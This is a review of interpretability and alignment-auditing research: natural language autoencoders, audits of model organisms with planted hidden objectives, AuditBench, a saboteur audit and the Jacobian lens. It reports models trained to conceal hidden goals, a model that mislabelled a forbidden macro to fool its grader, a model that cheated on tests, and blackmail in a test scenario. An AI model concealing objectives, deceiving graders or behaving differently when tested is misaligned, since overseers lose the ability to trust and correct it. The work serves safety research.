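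Zhang and Turner used one small model, Qwen, and a fifth of the training documents that Anthropic used for it. Their ordinary NLA was also far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, although the texts and judges differed. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower reconstruction score (0.61), which is another sign that the score doesn't measure accuracy. The experiment shows that a good reconstruction does not require true claims, but it does not show that claims about Opus 4.6 are as unreliable as those about Qwen.

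Denamganaï tested the reconstruction check on the NLA that Anthropic's researchers had released for Qwen2.5-7B. The test turned several descriptions into activations and measured which came closest to the real one. A conversation's own readout came closer than readouts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with copies that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", the original readout came closer only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Changing one claim increased the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one by 0.06 degrees on average, while using another conversation's readout increased it by about 24 degrees.

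"The model suspects a test" and "the model notices the format of a test" may be as close as "trademark" and "copyright". If so, the reconstruction score would hardly favour the true one. But the 60.2% comes from only 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 points. The claims compared were about the conversation, not the model. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original readouts were true. They often aren't, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%.

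Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several abilities of NLAs for Qwen3-8B during training. All of them improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but some abilities declined, including how well the readouts revealed a book's historical period. Rewarding claims that a judge could verify made the readouts more accurate. But applying this reward throughout training made them vague and full of hedges, so Bazzani and Mossing used it only for the last 50 steps.

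### The verbalizer's own knowledge

A readout could be true even if some of its information did not come from the activation, because the verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. For example, if an activation encodes a bug report about Django, a popular web framework, laid out in a certain way, the verbalizer might recognise SWE-bench even if the model under study had not.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in two older methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Both give a language model activations from another model, or from a copy of itself, and have it answer a question about them. The paper calls information privileged if researchers can get it from a model's internals but not by prompting the model.

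They began with questions that earlier researchers had used to test these methods, such as naming a country's currency. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly whether it read the activations through LIT or read only the original text. Patchscopes scored only 38%. Good results on these questions therefore don't show that either method reveals anything about the model being studied beyond the text it was given.

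Li and colleagues then trained a model on facts about invented people that the describing model had not learned. When both the people and their attributes were made up, neither method answered any questions correctly. They also gave the describing model the facts and read activations from a model that had never learned them. A faithful description should have contained none of these facts, but the methods answered between 12% and 50% of the questions correctly. Guessing could account for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but Li and colleagues conclude that the descriptions came mainly from the describing model's own knowledge.

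They did not test NLAs, and they used models with 8 billion weights and mostly short factual questions. An NLA's verbalizer also learns from reconstruction instead of from questions and answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it has less room to draw its own inferences, because it sees one activation and no question that hints at an answer. They call this speculation and concede that the verbalizer could in principle describe things that the activation does not contain. The verbalizer also begins as a copy of the model under study and has nearly the same knowledge, so it is hard to tell whether a description comes from the activation or from what the verbalizer already knows. Opus 4.6 certainly could recognise SWE-bench, but it is harder to establish whether it had done so at that token.

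Anurin's work on open-weight NLAs, which Denamganaï also describes, gives a related reason for doubt. One model's reconstructor could use readouts from another model's verbalizer, with a moderate loss of quality. This suggests that much of a readout summarizes the prompt in a way that would suit any model.

Bazzani and Mossing found contrary evidence. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost all of the 32 phrasings they tried, Qwen did better when given a few readouts of its own activations than when given the text. The readouts therefore contained information that Qwen had extracted from the text but did not report when asked. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the advantage of using readouts may shrink as models improve.

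These are all facts about a text's author, but Bazzani and Mossing also tested a question about the model itself. They showed Qwen a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then a final one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen answered the final question wrong, they ran it again without the misleading mark to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from the readout whether it had. Performance didn't improve after the first 100 training steps, or with any of their changes to the method. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances. If that is right, readouts may also be a poor way to find out whether Opus 4.6 would have acted differently if it hadn't recognised a test.

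### Belief or recognition of a format

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the three manipulations affected something inside Opus 4.6, but object to calling it a belief. The model may represent only that a prompt looks artificial or is laid out like a benchmark. Such a representation would be more common in tests than in real use, and less common after someone rewrote the prompts to be realistic. In their view, steering would affect it in the same way.

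The objection is strong against the rewritten prompts. The GPQA question lost its exam format and also became less recognisable as a test, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The objection is weaker against steering, because the vector came from a prompt that stated outright that the model was being tested. But the steering result may partly reflect the vector itself, so it isn't conclusive. They make a similar point about the reward experiment, where the edited state clearly affected the choice of number but could represent the instructions instead of a belief.

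Researchers could test this by varying a prompt's format and purpose separately. Many real users paste exam questions into Claude. If the readouts mention tests as often for these prompts as for GPQA questions, they probably reflect the format. Researchers could also tell the model, in a casual and realistic message, that it is being tested. If the readouts then mention a test, format can't be the reason, though they might only be repeating the message.

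A company that wants its safety tests to predict behaviour in real use has a problem if the model represents a difference between testing and real use, because its behaviour could depend on that difference whether or not it amounts to a belief. The manipulations are good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents some such difference on several tests, even where it writes nothing about it. They are also enough to compare tests, so a company could use readouts to find which ones most need rewriting. They do not show how strongly the model suspects a test, or that the suspicion changed what it did.

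Each readout also describes only one layer at one token, and the awareness measurements cover only Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their NLAs seem to work on other versions of the same model, but they did not study this carefully. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an NLA could be reused on lightly retrained versions of its model, with a noticeable loss of reconstruction quality only for the largest model they tried. Even if an NLA works on a new version of Claude, that version could recognise different tests, or stop recognising these, so the measurements would have to be repeated for each version.

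## Audits of models with a known hidden behaviour

Researchers can't look up whether Opus 4.6 really suspected a test, so they can't score its readouts against the truth. One alternative is to train a model to have a particular hidden behaviour, give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it. The trained model is called a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. A method that works on a model organism may not work on a model whose hidden behaviour wasn't deliberately trained in.

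### The hidden-objective audit

The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to produce answers that reward models score highly. A reward model is a network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human raters, and it may give high scores for things that people don't care about.

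Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe training a model in two stages. They first trained it on documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. They held back the other five, which makes it possible to check whether the model learned a general goal or only the 47 biases it was trained to act on.

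Four teams then investigated the model. The three that had its weights and samples of its training data found the objective. The fourth had only API access and did not find it, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* (March 2025).

This result doesn't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because every team with that access could also search the training data. The result could also be due to luck. If one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of its access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team.

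Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can replay the same game many times because they start each run afresh. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and training-data search won 13% of its runs. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The researchers found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning.

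But the interpretability tools may have been a second way of searching the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model organism's own data, but not with one trained on text without the documents about the Oxford paper. If an autoencoder has a feature for reward-model bias only because it learned from those documents, finding the feature is an indirect way of finding the documents.

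Auditors could also find the hidden behaviour without the weights or the data. The researchers had trained the model to conceal it when writing as the assistant, but not when writing the user's side of the conversation. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the rates for the original model. It revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples when made to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when made to continue a third-person text about "the assistant". At the higher rate, 20 samples would contain at least one leak about 91% of the time.

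Both tricks failed on the replication, a Llama 3.3 70B model, once the researchers had trained it not to reveal its hidden behaviour. The model still exploited the biases, including the ones held back from training. So whether these tricks expose a hidden behaviour depends on details of the model's training.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tried a sparse autoencoder that was built for ordinary Llama and not trained on the special documents. One of its 20 strongest features was active on those documents, and also when the model exploited biases as different as adding a country's population in brackets and recommending a film. This suggests that an autoencoder can be useful without being trained on the special documents. But on ordinary text the feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who relied on its usual label might well have ignored it. The researchers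 knew what they were looking for, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

### Auditing with text readouts

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the original Claude model to test whether an auditor could succeed without access to its training data. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text only. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no information about the published audit. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

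| Training data the auditor could search | Adding NLA readouts | Adding the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Raised wins from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Raised wins | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only | No gain, as search alone did well | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's public summary. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, produced readouts across the reply, and found text describing this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of reward-model bias.

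The auditing agent did better with only the pretraining text than with all the data. It tended to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so it searched the data from those stages when it had access to it. Without that access, it soon searched the pretraining text for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents.

The first row of the table is the best evidence so far that reading a model's internals can reveal a hidden objective without access to the data that produced it, but the result depends on some favourable choices. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work on this model organism had found a reward-model feature there. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read. When the researchers trained NLAs two-thirds of the way through the network, the depth they used for their other Claude experiments,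 the readouts mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

They also added a clause to the grading rules that counts evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the 2025 rules gave it too little credit. That seems reasonable, but it makes the size of the advantage depend partly on what the rules count as success. The readouts mainly helped auditors connect the model's odd habits to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits auditors found.

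The NLA also started as a copy of the model organism, as it would if a company audited its own model. Any given mention of the Oxford paper may therefore have come from the verbalizer's memory instead of the activation.

### When questioning would have been enough

An auditor with a white-box tool can usually question the model too, so a study can credit the tool with finding an answer that questioning alone would have given. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they made 720 model organisms to measure it.

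Each model is a Gemma model with 2 billion weights that reads ten labelled fields, such as the details of a car for sale, and answers yes or no. Its rule is a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. In a scenario about breaking a safety policy, for example, a model might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

A third of the models learned to add the true reason to their answers. Another third learned to give a confident false reason, based on fields the rule does not use. The rest learned to give only an answer.

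The auditor saw ten random inputs with the model's answers, sometimes with one extra source of information. One language model used this to guess the rule, and another applied the guess to 90 new inputs. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that they predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points either way:

| Extra information | Model gives no reason | True reason | False reason |
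|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients estimate how far a small change to each field would shift the model between yes and no. Relevance patching is a related way of scoring the fields. A team that tested relevance patching only on models that explain themselves truthfully, and never asked them for an explanation, would have reported a gain of 6.4 points from looking inside the models. It would have missed that simply asking the models "why" gained more, at 8.8 points.

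Relevance patching still gained 4.7 points when the model gave no reason and 3.7 points when it gave a false one, while the model's explanation was useless or slightly harmful. Sparse-autoencoder features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the questions and answers the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, and $Y$ the model's answer to a new input $X$. If $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, then

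$$\mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much $W$ tells you about $Y$ when you already know the rest. If the explanation gives the rule away, $I$ is close to zero and no tool can help much. A gain of five points requires an $I$ of at least 0.005 nats, a nat being a unit of information slightly larger than a bit.

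Most of the tools produced information about something other than the rule. The researchers scored each field with each tool and examined what the scores depended on. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores. It explained about 2% for the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations directly into token scores, while 47% depended on which field was being scored. The logit lens mostly showed what the prompt contained, which the auditor could already read.

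Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to cope with real audits. This is fair for gradients, which suit the task, but less convincing for sparse autoencoders. All ten fields appear in every prompt, so a tool that lists the concepts present will list them all, whichever ones matter. A hidden objective such as pleasing reward models might stand out more. The auditor also couldn't choose its own questions, which a real auditor could do.

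### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on more natural behaviours and let the auditor choose its own questions. It planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One model flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

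The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. The resulting models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. The milder version of this training used examples of good evasive answers. The stricter version, called KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining each behaviour with each way of planting it and each kind of concealment training produced 56 models.

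An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and needed no access to the target model's internals. The most successful of these made the target continue raw text outside the chat format, and with it the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

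White-box tools helped on only one kind of model:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Concealment training | Average change in success from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | +0.9 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

The researchers had refined their tools on 12 of the models, all of which had received the milder concealment training. This may partly explain why the gains didn't extend to KTO.

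A tool can lower an auditor's success rate by giving it false leads. One white-box tool steered the model towards honesty, which often produced false confessions of misbehaviour. The auditing agent followed these up, and its success rate dropped to 22.3%.

In other cases the tool found the right evidence, but the agent couldn't use it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they think it may narrow as agents improve. A low score in these audits can therefore be due to the agent as much as the tool.

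The interpretability tools performed best on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools, so the elicitation confounder applies even here.

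None of the white-box tools helped the agent with the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. One possible reason is that the tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts, and a behaviour that depends on who the user claims to be may leave little trace in those.

### White-box evidence before a release

Developers have to decide whether to release a model without knowing what hidden behaviours it has, if any. Anthropic audits its models before release and describes the results in the system card it publishes with each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce a case from the Claude Mythos Preview system card that shows what white-box evidence can contribute to a system card.

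During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway, and its script set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The model didn't explain why in its written output. The NLA readouts mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it.

Anyone who read the script could see the macro and the false label. The readouts suggest a motive, which matters because a model that deceives graders is more worrying than one that makes careless mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the readouts "surfaced evidence" of unwritten reasoning about grading. Anthropic's public summary goes further, saying they revealed that the model was "internally thinking about how to avoid detection". The more cautious wording fits better, because the researchers tested a similar interpretation by intervention only in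 Opus 4.6, in the experiment with odd and even numbers.

In the audit of Opus 4.6, readouts helped to explain why the model replied in Russian and why it ignored a faulty calculator, but people had already noticed both behaviours. Deciding whether to release a model also requires some assurance about behaviour that nobody has noticed, and readouts are hard to use for that because of their cost. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it becomes impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose where to look.

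Anthropic cites its pre-release audits when it argues that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter form of the usual audit, which relied on the models' behaviour, not their internals. They ran it on five models, having trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and left two harmless. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor reviewed the results.

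The auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence in individual conversations was easy to miss among thousands of others. The researchers conclude that their audit would catch a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage the company. This conclusion covers only overt sabotage, since they hadn't trained these models to hide what they were doing. They name concealment and evaluation awareness as harder cases still to test.

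White-box evidence could help most with detecting evaluation awareness, which a purely behavioural audit can miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to include readouts for it in future audits. Auditors could use these readouts to decide when to trust a clean result less.

### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who found that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A tendency that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace. Anthropic adds that an auditor may not be able to find particular data behind such a tendency, because there may be none.

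Training on documents that describe a behaviour also gives the model words for it. The Claude model organism's training documents described its habits as reward-model biases, and the successful readouts contained much the same phrase. A model that picked up a bad habit by trial and error might have no phrase for an NLA to produce. *AuditBench* offers some support for this. Across all the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, compared with 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. The two groups differ in both training data and concealment training, but models trained on documents also confessed more readily under either kind of concealment training.

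Auditors of model organisms also know that there is something to find. All 56 models in *AuditBench* have a hidden behaviour, and the agent faces no penalty for guessing wrong nine times out of ten. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to wrongly flag a harmless model. Treutlein and colleagues did include harmless models, and their auditor put the chance that each was a saboteur below 50%. That was low enough to win the game, but it would have called for more investigation before a release.

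Researchers have had a few successes with behaviour that nobody planted. The clearest is the discovery of the faulty training examples that caused the Russian replies. Cases like this avoid the problems of planted behaviour, but researchers can't calculate a success rate from them because they don't know how many causes the readouts missed.

Marks told VentureBeat that if skilled auditors look for a hidden goal and fail to find one, "that will provide some assurance". The success rates on model organisms give a rough idea of how much. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden objective, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds hidden objectives 13% of the time, as a single agent did in 2025, a clean result should lower her estimate to

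$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.87}{0.10 \times 0.87 + 0.90} \approx 8.8\%$$

It would fall to about 6% with the 42% that the combined agents achieved. Both figures assume that an objective that arose in ordinary training is as easy to find as one that researchers planted.

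## Whether internal findings show what a model is thinking

Researchers can score an audit of a model organism because they trained the hidden behaviour into the model. Nobody knows what an audit of an ordinary model should find, so someone who reads that Claude "suspects a test" has to decide whether this describes what Claude is thinking or only what a method produced.

Put together, the difficulties with the individual methods make an argument that she hasn't learned what it is thinking:

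1. The evidence from inside a model fits several explanations of how it reached its output.
2. The words attached to its internal states are the interpreter's.
3. Each method covers only part of the computation.
4. Nobody can measure a model's beliefs independently of the methods in dispute.
5. So internal findings do not give transparent access to a model's reasoning.

Researchers would have transparent access to a model's reasoning if they could read all of it without interpreting anything. A doctor looking at an X-ray doesn't have that kind of access to a broken bone, but she can still tell where the break is. The conclusion that researchers lack transparent access could therefore be true even if internal findings are good evidence of a model's reasoning.

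A model's "reasoning" can mean the causal process that produced an output, or it can mean beliefs and intentions, which are about something and can be true or mistaken. Researchers described how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, with one path estimating the size of the sum and another computing its last digit, without claiming that Haiku believes anything. The claim that Opus 4.6 suspects a test needs more evidence, because it is a claim about what the model believes.

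### Whether there is one explanation to find

The XOR network with 45,500 explanations supports premise 1, and so does the proof that any algorithm fits any network if the map between them is unrestricted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that there is still a definite explanation to find. The world has regularities, training data inherits them, and a network that does well on new inputs must have learned some of them. On this view, the steps by which the network uses those regularities to get from input to output are an explanation it already contains, and researchers extract this "ur-explanation" rather than invent one.

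An explanation of a model can be faithful in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, which is roughly what the 87% score for the indirect-object circuit measured. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the model's activations, layer by layer.

A model could compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in at least two ways. It could add first and get 21, then 42, then 49. It could also multiply out, getting 8 and 34, then 42, then 49. Both methods give the right answer, so we can't tell from the output which one the model uses. But only the first produces 21 as an intermediate result, and a researcher can look for 21 inside the model.

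This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there is no fact about how a network reaches its answer, but it is less effective against premise 1, which is about evidence. To check whether an activation "matches" the number 21, a researcher needs a rule for translating activations into numbers, and a permissive enough rule would make any activation match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the ur-explanation is unique. Even if they are right, the tests researchers use today can fail to rule out many candidates. They concede that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb. They also present the claim that people can understand the algorithms networks learn as a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

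Some sceptics go further and say that the best models will always be too complex to explain. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a professor at Stanford, replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on. That seems a good reason to keep trying, but the XOR network is also closed and deterministic, as well as tiny, and thousands of explanations still fitted its behaviour.

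Potts's advice to proceed claim by claim is more useful here. Two explanations may differ on which neurons act as an OR gate but both include the claim that the model computed 21. Premise 1 is a serious problem for a claim only if the surviving explanations differ on it.

### Reading the model's own vocabulary

Earlier methods support premise 2 well. People label features after reading passages, and the natural language autoencoder learned its way of writing from another model's guesses. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a method that instead takes its words from the vocabulary of the model under study. They begin by asking how much more likely the model would become to produce each word, now or later in the text, if an activation moved slightly in some direction.

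For a single prompt, a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, answers most of this question. The researchers average these matrices over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $h_{\mathrm{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one, and $W_U$ is the matrix the model normally uses to convert its last activation into token scores. This method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, produces a ranked list of tokens for any activation. Without $J_\ell$, it would be the older logit lens. The averaging is meant to identify what an activation tends to make the model say in general, rather than on one prompt.

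The method also gives each token its own direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations one can build by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and its contents are meaningful only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

Most of the results are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers repeated key ones on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Anthropic also published invited reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His group had an advance draft and reproduced the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

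### Swapping a spider for an ant

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. In its middle layers, the J-lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained, swapped the two amounts and changed nothing else. Sonnet then answered 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

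Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model uses the animal before it computes the number of legs. If the animal swap worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

Opus 4.5 also received the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The J-lens showed 21 first, 42 some layers later and 49 near the end, and patching experiments gave the same order. This is evidence that the model added 4 and 17 before multiplying.

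The researchers then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They obtained a representation of each concept without using the J-lens, divided it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and swapped each part separately. In one test, the model had to name something it was "thinking of", such as a sport, and in the other it had to answer a question with an unspoken middle step.

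| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five choices | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside it | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside it, with the J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only 6–7% of the variance in the first test and 10–15% in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. This is the best evidence in the paper because the J-lens's construction doesn't guarantee the second result. A direction chosen for its effect on words should affect what the model says it is thinking of, but it needn't affect how the model works out how many legs an animal has.

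Swaps fail fairly often, though. The researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in sixteen kinds of question, such as those about a country's capital or language. The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

### What the J-lens leaves out

One experiment shows why premise 3 still holds. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a roughly fixed length. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, and the J-lens showed no numbers. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared. Swapping the forties for the sixties then changed its answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not affect where it broke lines. Sonnet can therefore use a quantity that the J-lens doesn't show.

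A similar experiment used passages in Spanish. When "Spanish" was replaced with "French" inside the model, Sonnet identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The J-lens showed "Spanish" in both cases, so a word can appear there without affecting how the model does the task.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token. In the heaviest version, accuracy on questions with a middle step fell almost to zero, while scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification barely changed. Sonnet got much worse at summarising, translating and writing sonnets, and it coped better with school maths problems if it could write out its working. The paper's task results are more informative than Anthropic's public summary, which describes Claude as having "lost its higher-order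 cognitive functions".

A calculation ranks the words and no person chooses them, which removes part of the worry in premise 2. But a person still has to interpret the list. For example, "prompt injection" (hidden instructions planted in text that a model reads) appears as two separate words, and the person has to notice that they belong together. Gurnee and colleagues say that some lists make no sense to them.

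Even a clear word found inside a model can be misinterpreted. Researchers asked models to copy a sentence while not thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the finished chat model, "damn" and words like "failed" each appeared on more than 80% of trials, compared with 30% or fewer in the model before its chat training. The researchers suggest that these words may reflect something like annoyance at a failed attempt, but they call this speculative, since the words may be a response to the instruction itself rather than to failing at it.

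The J-lens gives a ranked list of single tokens and doesn't show how they fit together. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to the thought that spiders have eight legs, or to the question of whether they do. Headlines such as The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable thanks to Anthropic's new Jacobian* suggest running text, which the J-lens doesn't produce.

### The comparison with consciousness

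The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory. According to this theory, a person is conscious of something when it enters a shared space that many specialised parts of the brain can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has several functions of such a workspace. They don't claim that it reproduces the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether a model experiences anything.

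Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who developed the global neuronal workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in their review, but they also list differences between the model and the brain. Human working memory holds three or four items, while the J-space seemed to hold about 25, although later analyses suggested that these make up only a handful of ideas. The brain also sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single step.

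The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness and complains that experiments on language models are very hard to control. The charge of unfalsifiability may well hold against inferences about consciousness, but the claim about spiders is falsifiable, because the swap could have failed every time.

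Nanda considers the comparison with the brain the least interesting part and sets it aside. He is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives rough access to it, though he is not convinced of all the details. He expects the method to miss concepts that have no single token. He also warns that errors in the directions do more harm when researchers use the directions to change a model than when they only read from it.

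### What would count as a belief

Premise 4 is hard to deny, but nobody observes a person's beliefs directly either. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model should know.
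- Coherence: it respects logic, so it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true.
- Uniformity: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

The early truth classifiers failed on coherence because they did not handle negation correctly. The standard deception probe detects some kinds of lie and misses others, so it does badly on uniformity.

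The readouts of Opus 4.6 did not settle whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested changed its behavior, which is what the standard of use requires. The J-lens adds some evidence from a related model, Sonnet 4.5. When that model reads the emails in the blackmail test, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the J-lens readout before it writes anything. The Decoder reports that when researchers removed the directions for those words, the model tried to blackmail its supervisor in some runs.

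In his review, Nanda suggests the more mundane explanation that removing the directions may simply stop the model from writing that the scenario looks fake, and what it writes affects what it does next. He still expects a real effect in the same direction, because before the removal the model hadn't blackmailed anyone even in runs where it didn't write that the scenario looked fake. Coherence would need a separate test, such as checking whether a model that represents the emails as fake also stops representing the engineer as someone it could harm.

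David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should identify a model's attitudes to propositions as well as its concepts. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "this is a test", whereas "test" alone is a concept. A model might believe that proposition, doubt it or merely suppose it. Chalmers sets researchers the goal of "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's attitudes and the propositions they are about.

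By this standard, the J-lens provides concepts but not propositions or attitudes. Natural language autoencoders write whole sentences, including "this feels like a constructed scenario", but a word such as "feels" may only reflect how the autoencoders learned to write. No current method produces the kind of log Chalmers describes with each line reliable enough to trust.

### Injected concepts

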